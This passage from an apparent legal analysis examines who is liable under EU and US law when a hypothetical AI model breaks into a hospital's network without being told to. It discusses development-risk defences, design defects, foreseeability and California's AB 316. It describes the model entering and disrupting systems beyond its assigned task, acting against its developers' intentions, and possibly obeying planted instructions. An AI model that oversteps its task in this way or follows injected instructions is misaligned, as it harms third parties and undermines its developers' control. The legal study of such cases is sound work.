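On the release-date reading, the manufacturer can choose the release date and need only prove that nobody could have discovered the defect then, even if discovery became possible a week later. This is a natural meaning of "or" in a list of things that a defendant may prove. A developer could also argue that Article 7, on defectiveness, explicitly applies a later date "where the manufacturer retains control", while Article 11 has no such words.

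On the whole-period reading, the "or" separates products that leave the manufacturer's control at release from those that do not. A company that sells a hammer only has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable at the date of sale, while one that can still update its product has to prove that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as it had control.

The preamble to the EU directive supports the whole-period reading. Under recital 52, the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered while the product was within the manufacturer's control, and the recital does not mention the release date. According to recital 50, manufacturers normally lose control of a product when they release it, but digital technology lets them keep control for longer.

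The structure of Article 11 supports the same conclusion. Knowledge rarely disappears, so if nobody could discover a defect during months of use, nobody could have discovered it at release either. If manufacturers could choose between the release date and the period of control, they would always choose the release date, and the words about control would add nothing.

The release-date reading also creates a problem when an update introduces a defect. A developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at release because it did not yet exist. Article 11(1)(e) would then restore most of the protection that Article 11(2) removes. Parziale's view avoids this result by limiting the defence to defects present from the start, but it still leaves the words about control without a function.

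The whole-period reading therefore seems better. It also fits the European Court of Justice's practice of interpreting a manufacturer's defences narrowly. The point is not settled, though, because a recital can help explain an article but cannot override it, and no court has yet applied the new wording. A national court that is unsure can refer the question to the European Court of Justice.

If courts adopt the whole-period reading, they will also need to decide when the period ends. A developer may still control a model years after an accident, so Article 11(1)(e), taken literally, would let a test invented in 2029 defeat the defence for an injury in 2027. Ending the period at the date of the injury would be more sensible, since later knowledge could not have prevented it. The wording also gives the developer no time to react. If the defect first became discoverable on the evening before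 the injury, the defence would fail even though nobody could have prepared an update by morning. That would be harsh in negligence, but strict liability does not depend on whether the developer had a fair chance to act.

### Products that develop unexpected behaviour

Recital 32 of the 2024 Directive concerns products that learn or acquire new features after release. It says that manufacturers should remain liable when harm results from a product they designed "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The patients would cite this sentence and argue that, if manufacturers are always liable for unexpected behaviour, the developer can hardly defend itself by showing that Model 2's behaviour was unexpected.

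The developer has a good answer, because recital 32 explains Article 7, which defines a defect, and does not mention the defences in Article 11. On this reading, a manufacturer cannot argue that its product was safe merely because nobody expected it to do harm, but it can still try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Recital 52 has no exception for AI, and legislators are unlikely to have used a sentence in the preamble to abolish a defence that the main text keeps. Recital 32 also may not cover Model 2, which acquired its dangerous ability in training rather than after release.

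The recital is more useful to the patients as an argument about what was known. Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is a risk inherent in any product that uses AI, so manufacturers cannot treat it as unknown. This resembles Burton's reasoning about blood. Izquierdo Grau's argument has the same weakness as the patients' broad description of the risk in the hospital case, because a developer can know that a model may behave unexpectedly without knowing what it will do. Recital 32 would help the patients most if they combined it with evidence of earlier intrusions by similar models.

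### Continuous learning as a new release

Under recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning may substantially modify a product. The law then treats the product as new, and it counts as released or put into service when the modification happens.

Article 4(18) uses the threshold for a substantial modification in product safety rules, where they set one. For high-risk AI systems, Recital 128 of the AI Act excludes changes through learning from substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment, the check before release, covered them. Where safety rules set no threshold, a substantial modification must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

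An AI assistant that learned to break into networks while in use would probably meet both conditions. The developer could avoid the new date by showing that its risk assessment had foreseen the change, but it could then hardly claim that nobody could have known about it. If the assistant learned gradually, the new date could be hard to set, because there may be no particular day on which it became a different product.

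Most large language models do not change their weights while customers use them, so updates are likely to matter more than changes during use. Suppose the developer of Model 2 releases an update on 1 June 2027 that gives the model a new, dangerous ability. If the update is a substantial modification, then even on the release-date reading the developer must account for what anyone could have discovered by 1 June. The ten-year limit on claims also starts again. On the whole-period reading, the new date makes less difference to the defence, because the developer is already answerable for the whole time it controls the model.

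Recital 40 may also determine which Directive applies. If a developer released a model while the 1985 Directive applied and substantially modifies it in 2027, the modified model arguably counts as a new product under the 2024 Directive. A developer that wants to stay under the old rules would therefore have a reason to describe its updates as minor.

### The dates in the hospital case

The 1985 Directive would not apply to a model released in March 2027, but using its test on the same facts helps show what has changed. The table assumes that Model 2 was defective at release, that the developer could update it throughout, and that the period in the whole-period reading ends on the date of the injuries.

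| | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive, release-date reading | 2024 Directive, whole-period reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the defect must have been undiscoverable | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March to 1 July |
| Use of the log entry of 1 May | Evidence of what a test could have found by 1 March | The same | Also evidence that the defect was discoverable before the injuries |
| Result if the defect was discoverable by 1 March | Defence fails | Defence fails | Defence fails |
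| Result if it first became discoverable on 1 May | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence fails |
| Result if it was still undiscoverable on 1 July | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |

The log entry helps the patients on every reading. If the Model 1 agent found the ability with tools the developer already had in February, the developer will struggle to prove that nobody could have found it by 1 March. If the agent noticed the ability only because customers had used Model 2 in ways that no test had covered, the entry is weaker evidence. The patients would then need the whole-period reading, and the developer would argue that an entry nobody had read was not accessible knowledge.

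In the February variant, if the 2024 Directive applies at all, the relevant period would start with the developer's first internal use of Model 2 in the EU and end with the injuries on 1 February. The log entry did not yet exist, so the choice between the two readings matters much less. The parties would mainly dispute what testing could have revealed before the developer began to use the model, or in the short time between then and the injuries.

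## Testing a state-of-the-art argument in US product liability

If a California court treats Model 2 as a product, the developer may answer the patients' strict product claim by arguing that the model met the state of the art. American lawyers use that phrase for three arguments, and one that defeats a claim about warnings may not help against a claim about design. States also differ on which side has the burden of proof.

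### Three meanings of "state of the art"

"State of the art" sometimes means industry custom. The developer of Model 2 would then call witnesses from other AI companies to testify that they did not test for unprompted break-ins either. The phrase can also mean the best technology a company could feasibly have used. The developer would then argue that no training method available in February 2027 could have removed the dangerous ability without ruining Model 2 for ordinary programming. In other cases it means the limit of what anyone could have known, which is close to the EU development-risk defence.

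Custom is the weakest of these arguments, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1979 the New Jersey Supreme Court observed that the state of the art includes "other design alternatives within practical and technological limitations" as well as common practice. Justice Pashman quoted that passage in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), where he also explained that a danger is knowable if a scientist could have recognised it using the research methods or tests of the time, even if none had.

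A danger can be well known even when nobody can remove it, as hepatitis in donated blood was before there was a test. Conversely, a simple limit on which computers Model 2 could contact might have protected the hospital, even if nobody could have known that the model would attack a hospital.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines the three kinds of defect. It does not bind courts, and some depart from it.

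A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design "even though all possible care was exercised" in making it. The state of the art is no defence to such a claim, so the patients have a reason to call Model 2's behaviour a manufacturing defect. Some AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The patients could treat such a document as the intended design, and a model that attacks a hospital clearly departs from it.

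This argument would probably fail because Model 2, unlike the cracked German bottle, was the same for every customer. If any unwanted behaviour counted as a manufacturing defect, the separate rules on design would also have little effect. The patients would have a better case if the developer's staff had approved a plan that excluded certain data and a Model 1 agent had trained Model 2 on that data anyway. Model 2 would then differ from what the developer had decided to build. But if the staff approved only a vague summary and Model 1 chose the details, it is hard to say what design the developer intended.

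A design is defective under section 2(b) if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. The developer can therefore argue that no safer design was feasible, that nobody could have foreseen the risk, or both.

Section 2(c) applies a similar test to warnings, covering foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced. Parties in these cases mostly argue about what the company could have known. They seldom dispute whether a warning was feasible, since a company that knows of a danger can usually describe it at almost no cost.

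### Should a company pay for an unknowable danger?

The claimants in *Beshada* were workers exposed to asbestos, some as early as the 1930s, and the families of workers who had died. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers, and had thought that only workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more dust, were at risk. A Texas judge had found that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed that the manufacturers' account was true but held that it made no difference, because without a warning the products were unsafe regardless of what anyone knew at the time.

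The court reasoned that manufacturers can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices, while an injured worker bears the whole loss. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price an undiscoverable danger. The court answered that a company also cannot price a discoverable danger it has missed, and strict liability already covered such dangers.

It also pointed out that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. If companies have to pay for dangers they failed to discover, they have a reason to look harder. This argument is particularly strong for AI. University doctors could study asbestos workers without the manufacturers' help, but outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so the developer largely decides how much anyone can know about it.

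Finally, the court worried that each side at trial would need experts to speculate about what science could have discovered in a particular year. They might then have to work out what the industry would have known if it had spent a proper amount on research in earlier years.

New Jersey retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was a small child. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect. The court held that a company must warn only of dangers it knew of or could have learned about from reasonably obtainable information. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," Justice Schreiber wrote. The court limited the asbestos decision to its own circumstances without overruling it.

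*Feldman* still sets a demanding standard. A manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field, and complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning before any study has proved the cause. For an AI developer, such complaints could include customers' reports of strange behaviour. The manufacturer also has to prove that the information was unavailable, because it is the expert, often does the testing and sells the product for profit.

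The Supreme Court of California took a similar view of knowledge in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard, blamed asbestos for his lung disease. Justice Panelli held that the manufacturers could present evidence that the risk was unknowable, reasoning that they would otherwise become insurers of everyone who used their products. He also relied on an earlier prescription drug decision, in which the court feared that companies would stop developing new products if later discoveries could make them liable for old ones.

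*Anderson* keeps strict liability for failure to warn distinct from negligence. A company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability in negligence, but it would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Mosk thought the difference was often small in practice, since under either rule the company is liable only if it knew or could have known of the risk.

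Massachusetts once presumed that a company knew every risk of its product, a rule it had based partly on New Jersey's asbestos decision. It abandoned the rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Justice Greaney wrote that the law aims "to induce conduct that is capable of being performed", and no company can warn of a risk that it cannot discover. A company is still responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, and it must warn buyers of risks discovered after the sale.

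The new rule did not help the defendants, because the jury had also found negligence. The implants' manufacturer had received 129 complaints about ruptures in 1976, and its silicone gel had failed a ninety-day toxicity test that the company apparently never repeated.

The Montana Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected the state-of-the-art argument in *Sternhagen v. Dow Co.* (1997). Charles Sternhagen worked for a crop-spraying business in the summers of 1948 to 1950, became a radiologist and later died of cancer. His estate blamed the weedkiller 2,4-D. The chemical companies denied that it had caused the cancer and said that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The court held that their knowledge was irrelevant under strict liability, partly because manufacturing is now so complex and secretive that an injured person can hardly ever prove carelessness. It denied that this made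 companies insurers of their products, because the claimant still had to prove a defect, show that it caused the injury and trace it to the defendant.

That answer is more convincing for designs than for warnings. A jury can find a design dangerous without asking what its designer knew. But a claimant has much less to prove if a product is defective merely because it lacks a warning that nobody could have written. The rule in *Vassallo* therefore seems fairer for warnings, provided courts take the duty to test seriously. The rule does not protect a developer that could have found a danger but did not look for it.

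### State statutes and the burden of proof

Several states have put their answers into legislation. Three statutes show how much the wording can matter.

In Louisiana, the manufacturer must prove that it did not know of the danger and could not have known "in light of then-existing reasonably available scientific and technological knowledge".

In Texas, a plaintiff alleging a design defect must prove that a safer design was feasible. But that design need not have existed, because the statute covers designs that were possible with "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge".

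Montana's legislature weakened the state's strict rule in 2023. The Montana Code Annotated's *Liability of seller of product for physical harm to user or consumer* (2025) now gives sellers a defence if the product could not have been made safer by "a reasonable alternative that was available" when it was first sold. The change covers claims that arose on or after 4 May 2023, according to *Montana Significantly Revises Its Product Liability Laws* by the law firm White and Williams.

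The Montana defence depends on whether a safer alternative was available, and it does not mention what the seller could have known. If a safer design was available but the danger was unknowable, *Sternhagen* may still make the seller liable. The outcome is less clear for warnings, because the defence also covers labelling. A seller would argue that a warning about an unknowable danger was not available. The claimant would reply that the court treats the seller as having known of the danger, so the seller could have written the warning.

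In California, the burden of proof depends on the type of claim. In a warning case, the claimant must prove that the risk was known or knowable. In a design case, the claimant can rely on *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.

The statutes also use different dates. Montana's defence uses the date of first sale, while the Louisiana and Texas rules use the date the product left the manufacturer's control. That date is easy to identify for a ladder, but a model that runs on its developer's servers arguably never leaves the developer's control. The patients could therefore argue for a date much later than release, as they would under the whole-period reading of the EU defence. The developer would answer that the legislatures had ordinary sales in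 mind and meant the date when customers first received the product.

### What counts as a reasonable alternative design

*Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls the requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design the *Restatement*'s most notable and controversial feature. An older test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abandoned or restricted that test in favour of weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Some states that weigh the two do not require an alternative design in every case.

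For Model 2, an alternative could be a different training method or the same model with stricter controls, such as software that blocks access to unfamiliar networks or requires a person's approval first. The patients would not have to build a rival model, because the *Restatement*'s comments allow expert evidence that a design was practical even if no company had adopted it.

Controls on access would probably be the patients' best choice, because they can prevent harm from abilities that nobody has discovered. The developer would reply that customers pay for an agent that works alone, and that an agent that keeps stopping for approval is much less useful. A jury would have to weigh that loss of usefulness against the danger. The patients' case would be stronger if the controls restricted only actions that Model 2 rarely needed for its work.

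AI-automated research should make more alternative designs feasible, because agents can write and test many variations of a training method in the time a human team needs for a few. If Model 1 ran thousands of experiments to make Model 2 better at programming, the developer will struggle to argue that running a few more to make Model 2 safer would have been impractical. The records might even include a safer version that Model 1 tested and rejected because it scored slightly lower on programming. That would be strong evidence for the patients, although the developer could still argue that the lost performance mattered.

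The developer's main objection would be that the argument relies on hindsight. By a trial in 2029, a newer model might design a safe version of Model 2 in an afternoon, but that would not prove that anyone could have done so in 2027. Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* illustrates the problem using the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which had no seats, brakes or landing gear. A modern engineer could easily improve it, but could hardly do so with the technology of 1903. Even in *Sternhagen*, the court kept its earlier rule that evidence of alternative designs is admissible only if those designs existed when the product was made.

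The objection is good but has limits. The patients' expert should use only the models, data and computing power that the developer could have used before 1 March 2027, which included Model 1. If Model 1 could have produced a safer design in February but nobody used it to do so, the design seems to have been "reasonably achievable" in the Texas sense. A design nobody had yet produced was less clearly "available" under the Montana statute.

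Cheap automated experiments undermine the claim that no safer design was feasible more than the claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Agents choose between designs by comparing test scores, so if none of their tests measures unprompted break-ins, they may generate a thousand alternatives without producing evidence of which are safer. An ability may also be absent from the small models used in early experiments and appear only after a full training run, which remains expensive.

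### When a malfunction is enough

Sometimes an accident is itself good evidence of a defect. If a new car's steering fails on its first drive, the injured driver may not need to identify the faulty part or propose a better design. Under section 3 of the *Restatement*, a jury may infer that the product was defective when sold if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes.

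This rule would help the patients because the cause of Model 2's behaviour may be impossible to identify among the model's billions of numbers. If the customer had asked Model 2 to reconcile some invoices and it had shut down a hospital instead, the patients could reasonably ask a jury to infer a defect, because software that works properly does not do that.

But the patients would have to address other explanations. The customer might have told Model 2 to attack the hospital, or an outsider might have planted instructions in a document that the model read. A complete record of the session would help rule these out. If the record shows planted instructions, the patients could still argue that a safe model would have ignored them, but they would then be alleging a specific weakness in the model's design.

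The inference is also weaker when a harmful act helps to complete the customer's task. If the customer wanted scarce medical supplies and Model 2 broke into the hospital's ordering system to get them, the developer could argue that the model had worked, only too aggressively. The model may still be defective, but the patients would probably have to prove that under the ordinary rules for design defects.

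### The product theories in the hospital case

The table assumes that the hospital is in California and that Model 2 counts as a product.

| Theory | What the patients would argue | Effect if nobody could have known of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Model 2 departed from its intended design | None, but the theory probably fails unless something went wrong in training |
| Design: consumer expectations | An ordinary consumer would not expect the model to attack a hospital | Probably none |
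| Design: risks and benefits | The risks outweighed the benefits, as a safer design would show | Probably little in California; under section 2(b), the claim fails |
| Failure to warn | Customers needed a warning about unprompted break-ins | The claim fails for the period when the danger was unknowable |
| Malfunction | The attack itself points to a defect | Limited, if the court accepts the inference |

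The patients would probably do best with a design claim. Justice Broussard, agreeing with the result in *Anderson*, emphasised that the decision concerned warnings. He wrote that if a claimant relies only on consumer expectations, evidence that the danger was unknowable may be irrelevant. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which jurors can judge from users' everyday experience how safe the product should be. Jurors may feel confident that an AI office assistant should not attack hospitals, but the developer would say that nobody yet has settled expectations of AI agents and that the question needs experts.

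If the judge agreed with the developer, the jury would weigh risks against benefits. Under *Barker*, jurors judge the danger of the design "through hindsight", and Justice Mosk quoted a later appeal decision in which the manufacturer is treated as knowing what scientists now know about the risk. The developer could still dispute whether a safer design was feasible in 2027, but it would gain little by proving it could not have known of the danger.

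The practical difficulty with a warning claim is that the patients never used Model 2, so they would have to show that a warning would have led the customer to restrict the model or choose another. Some states make this easier. An opinion published by the New Jersey Courts sets out a presumption that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it, although a court would have to extend that presumption to cover a business customer. The developer's standard notice that AI "may behave unexpectedly" would not help the developer much, because it would not tell a customer what to guard against, and *Anderson* describes overly broad warnings as practically useless.

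The log entry of 1 May could matter even if the danger was unknowable at release. Feldman took the antibiotic from 1960 to 1963, and in November 1962 its manufacturer proposed a warning to the US drug regulator. The court in *Feldman* held that the manufacturer could not plead ignorance for the following year, when it was still selling the drug without a warning. The developer continued to supply Model 2 throughout May and June. If the log entry counts as the developer's knowledge, the patients could argue that it should have warned its customers from then on. New Jersey and Massachusetts also recognise a duty to warn existing customers about dangers discovered after a sale.

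If the log entry does not count, the patients would have to show what testing could have revealed. Under *Vassallo*, a failure to test is evidence of a defect, not a separate ground for liability, and it may be irrelevant unless a test would have produced useful information. An expert would have to identify a test that was available at the time and explain why it would probably have exposed Model 2's tendency to break into networks, not just show that the developer ran too few tests.

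## Judging foreseeability in US negligence and abnormally dangerous activity claims

If a California court treats Model 2 as a service, or if the harm happens in February before any release, the patients will probably have to sue for negligence. The developer can argue that no reasonable company would have expected its model to attack a hospital, and that argument can defeat the claim at three stages.

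### Duty, breach and scope of liability

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The injury must also fall within the scope of liability, a requirement US courts usually call proximate cause. Abungu explains that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and scope, and that judges decide duty while juries usually decide the other two.

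The classic case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally knocked down a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote for liability.

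Courts in most states still consider foreseeability when they decide duty, though those in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it. According to Abungu, New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer there could argue early on that nobody could have anticipated the particular failure.

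California courts ask a more general question. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a man died when his pickup veered off the road and hit the lorry. The state's Supreme Court considered whether stopping beside a freeway is, in general, likely enough to lead to collisions, and left the details of the accident to the jury.

At the breach stage, jurors compare the danger with the precautions available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. A defendant is careless if

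B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. Suppose that software restricting the networks Model 2 could contact would have cost $2 million and removed a 1% risk of injuries worth $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful developer would have paid for the restriction.

P is the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. A developer that calls the attack unforeseeable is in effect arguing that P was close to zero. For that argument to succeed, P must have been 0.4% or less, because the possible loss is so large that the restriction in the example is worth its cost at any higher risk.

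Jurors do not have to find that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The *Restatement* gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The hunter is careless because the child might shoot someone, so he is not liable if she drops the gun and breaks her toe.

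An injury can be within the scope of liability even if an odd chain of events led to it. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

### How generally to describe the harm

As with the EU defence, the outcome will often depend on how generally the court describes the danger. The table gives four possible descriptions of the attack on the hospital.

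| Description | Foreseeable by February 2027? | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model does something unexpected | Yes | It covers almost any accident and does not indicate which precautions to take |
| An agent enters other people's computer systems without permission and disrupts them | Very probably | It includes minor intrusions as well as disasters |
| An agent disables a hospital while working for a customer | Arguably | It adds details that may not affect what a careful developer would do |
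| Model 2 exploits this particular flaw in this hospital's software | No | It would excuse almost every defendant |

The developer will find it hard to argue against the second description after the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. It would prefer the fourth description, and a court that accepted that one would dismiss the claim.

The risk standard offers a principled way to choose because it starts from the precaution the developer failed to take. If the patients argue that the developer should have restricted Model 2's access to networks, the reason for that restriction is that an agent might enter and disrupt other people's systems. Hospitals depend on such systems, and years of criminal attacks on hospitals had shown that patients may suffer when the systems fail. The restriction would have blocked the attack whichever flaw Model 2 used, so the particular flaw does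 not matter. But if the developer was careless only in failing to test for inaccurate medical advice, the patients' injuries would result from a different risk and the claim should fail.

The parties can still argue about a precaution's purpose under this approach, but neither can simply choose the description that suits its case.

### Abungu's case for a broad duty

Abungu proposes that courts settle the question of duty in advance by treating as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent acts against the intentions of the people who built it.) The claimant would not have to show that anyone could have predicted how the agent would cause the injury.

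Abungu illustrates the proposal with an AI agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, causing the patient's death. Where courts examine duty case by case, the developer could argue that the mistake arose from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under his rule, the claim by the patient's estate would reach a jury.

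The proposal rests on Abungu's argument that developers choose to build models they cannot fully understand or control. A critic might object that opacity is inherent in large neural networks, but Abungu replies that developers could use more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees. This is not very convincing for Model 2, because a decision tree could not do that model's work, and the real alternative would have been not to build it. His argument is stronger on autonomy, since a developer can give the same model less freedom to act.

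Two other legal writers, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu concedes that this argument has some force, but answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, that compensating injured people is also a goal, and that a broader duty may encourage general precautions.

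His reform is fairly modest. It leaves breach and scope unchanged, so a jury could still find that the attack came about too unexpectedly. Because it covers only personal injury, it would not help the hospital recover lost income. It would also make little difference in California, where courts already consider duty in general terms.

### When the model's conduct is enough

If the patients establish a duty, they must still prove carelessness, and the company holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors in 2024, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model's behaviour should sometimes be enough to take the case to a jury.

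He generally prefers negligence to strict liability. Negligence covers internal use, which product liability mostly does not cover, and it lets courts consider public benefits that the developer is not paid for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher.

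He defends negligence with reservations, partly because any tort liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, and partly because proving carelessness can be expensive even when a model has behaved outrageously. He would therefore let jurors infer carelessness from a clear "behavioral malfunction". Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is the kind that ordinarily results from negligence.

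Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it departed from the developer's specific intentions. An unprompted attack on a hospital would probably qualify under any of these definitions.

The patients could then reach the jury without expert evidence about the developer's procedures. This would help them considerably, because suitable experts may be hard to find. Many people at independent testing organisations used to work for the leading developers, and the organisations rely on those developers for access to their models. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

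### Is this strict liability under another name?

Together, Abungu's and Ramakrishnan's proposals could bring negligence close to strict liability. If describing the harm broadly makes it foreseeable and the attack itself is evidence of carelessness, the patients might win without identifying anything the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that his rule moves negligence somewhat in that direction.

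In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) identifies a related problem in product law. Developers often express safety goals as prohibitions, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the developer's intentions and counts as a malfunction, even if the design was careful and the crash was unavoidable. Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

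His argument is a good reason not to define a malfunction solely by the developer's own goals, but it has less force against a definition limited to conduct that would be criminal if a person did it. That definition would cover breaking into a hospital's network but not an honest mistake in a diagnosis. Under the milder version of Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could also still win by persuading the jury that its tests and controls were reasonable, which it could not do under strict liability.

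A different objection is that courts cannot say what reasonable care requires in frontier research. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier the view that AI's norms are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. Jurors may also struggle to compare developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims.

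Weil, a law professor, sees the difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan quotes a later manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence fails when harm comes from behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all may be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that releases a model despite a substantial risk of dangerous behaviour is in a similar position. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

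This answer is persuasive if the developer knew, or should have known, that a substantial risk remained. It is less persuasive if the developer reasonably thought the risk was small. Even then, the patients could focus on familiar precautions, such as limiting network access or stopping an agent that leaves its assigned task, instead of asking jurors to judge a whole research programme. Jurors can assess these precautions without knowing the best way to train a model.

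### What AB 316 leaves open

AB 316, a 2025 California law, took effect on 1 January 2026. As published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The statute preserves other affirmative defences, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence that someone else was at fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to a California Legislature analysis.

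The argument that Model 2 acted on its own and the argument that the attack was unforeseeable both rely on the fact that nobody told the model to enter the hospital's network. A judge may therefore have to explain to jurors how they are allowed to use that fact.

The exception's wording is slightly awkward. The claimant in a negligence case has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so a defendant who denies this is not raising an affirmative defence. A claimant might therefore argue that the exception does not protect such a denial. That argument would probably fail, because the prohibition covers only the claim that the AI acted autonomously.

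AB 316 could be more useful if the developer tries to blame Model 1. The definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, which would include Model 1, and the developer clearly used Model 1. If the developer argued that Model 1, not its staff, was responsible for the dangerous ability, the patients could reply that this is the same prohibited defence applied to an earlier model. The developer would also struggle to assign Model 1 a share of the fault, because the statute preserves arguments about the fault of a "person or entity". The developer could still blame the hospital for poor security or the customer for careless instructions.

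### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Strict liability for such activities does not require a defect or a sale. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite.

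An abnormally dangerous activity claim therefore still depends on foreseeability. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. Under section 20, that admission is of limited help to the patients, because ignorance of a model's abilities does not show that the risk is large. The developer could also point out that METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July 2026 models were low.

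The patients would have to show that the activity was known to be highly dangerous and that their injuries resulted from that danger, but not that anyone foresaw Model 2's particular ability. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), mother mink on a farm more than two miles away killed their young after blasting frightened them. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to impose strict liability, because the risk of frightening animals is not what makes blasting exceptionally dangerous. If the danger of automated research is that it produces models with unknown and harmful abilities, an attack on a hospital is much more closely related to that danger than the loss of the mink was to the danger of blasting.

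The requirement that the risk remain despite reasonable care creates a tactical problem for the patients. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Posner declined to hold the shipper strictly liable, reasoning that careful handling could have prevented the leak and that negligence law was therefore adequate. If the patients argue that a simple restriction on network access would have prevented the attack, they give the court a similar reason to reject strict liability. They can plead negligence and strict liability as alternatives, but evidence for one will tend to weaken the other.

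Weil argues that training frontier models is not an activity of common usage, because few organisations have the necessary computing power. But the *Restatement*'s comments treat electricity supply as common even when one company provides it, because its wires run throughout the community. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to more developers. The patients would do better to define the activity narrowly, as letting models design their successors with little human review, whereas the developer would call it software development.

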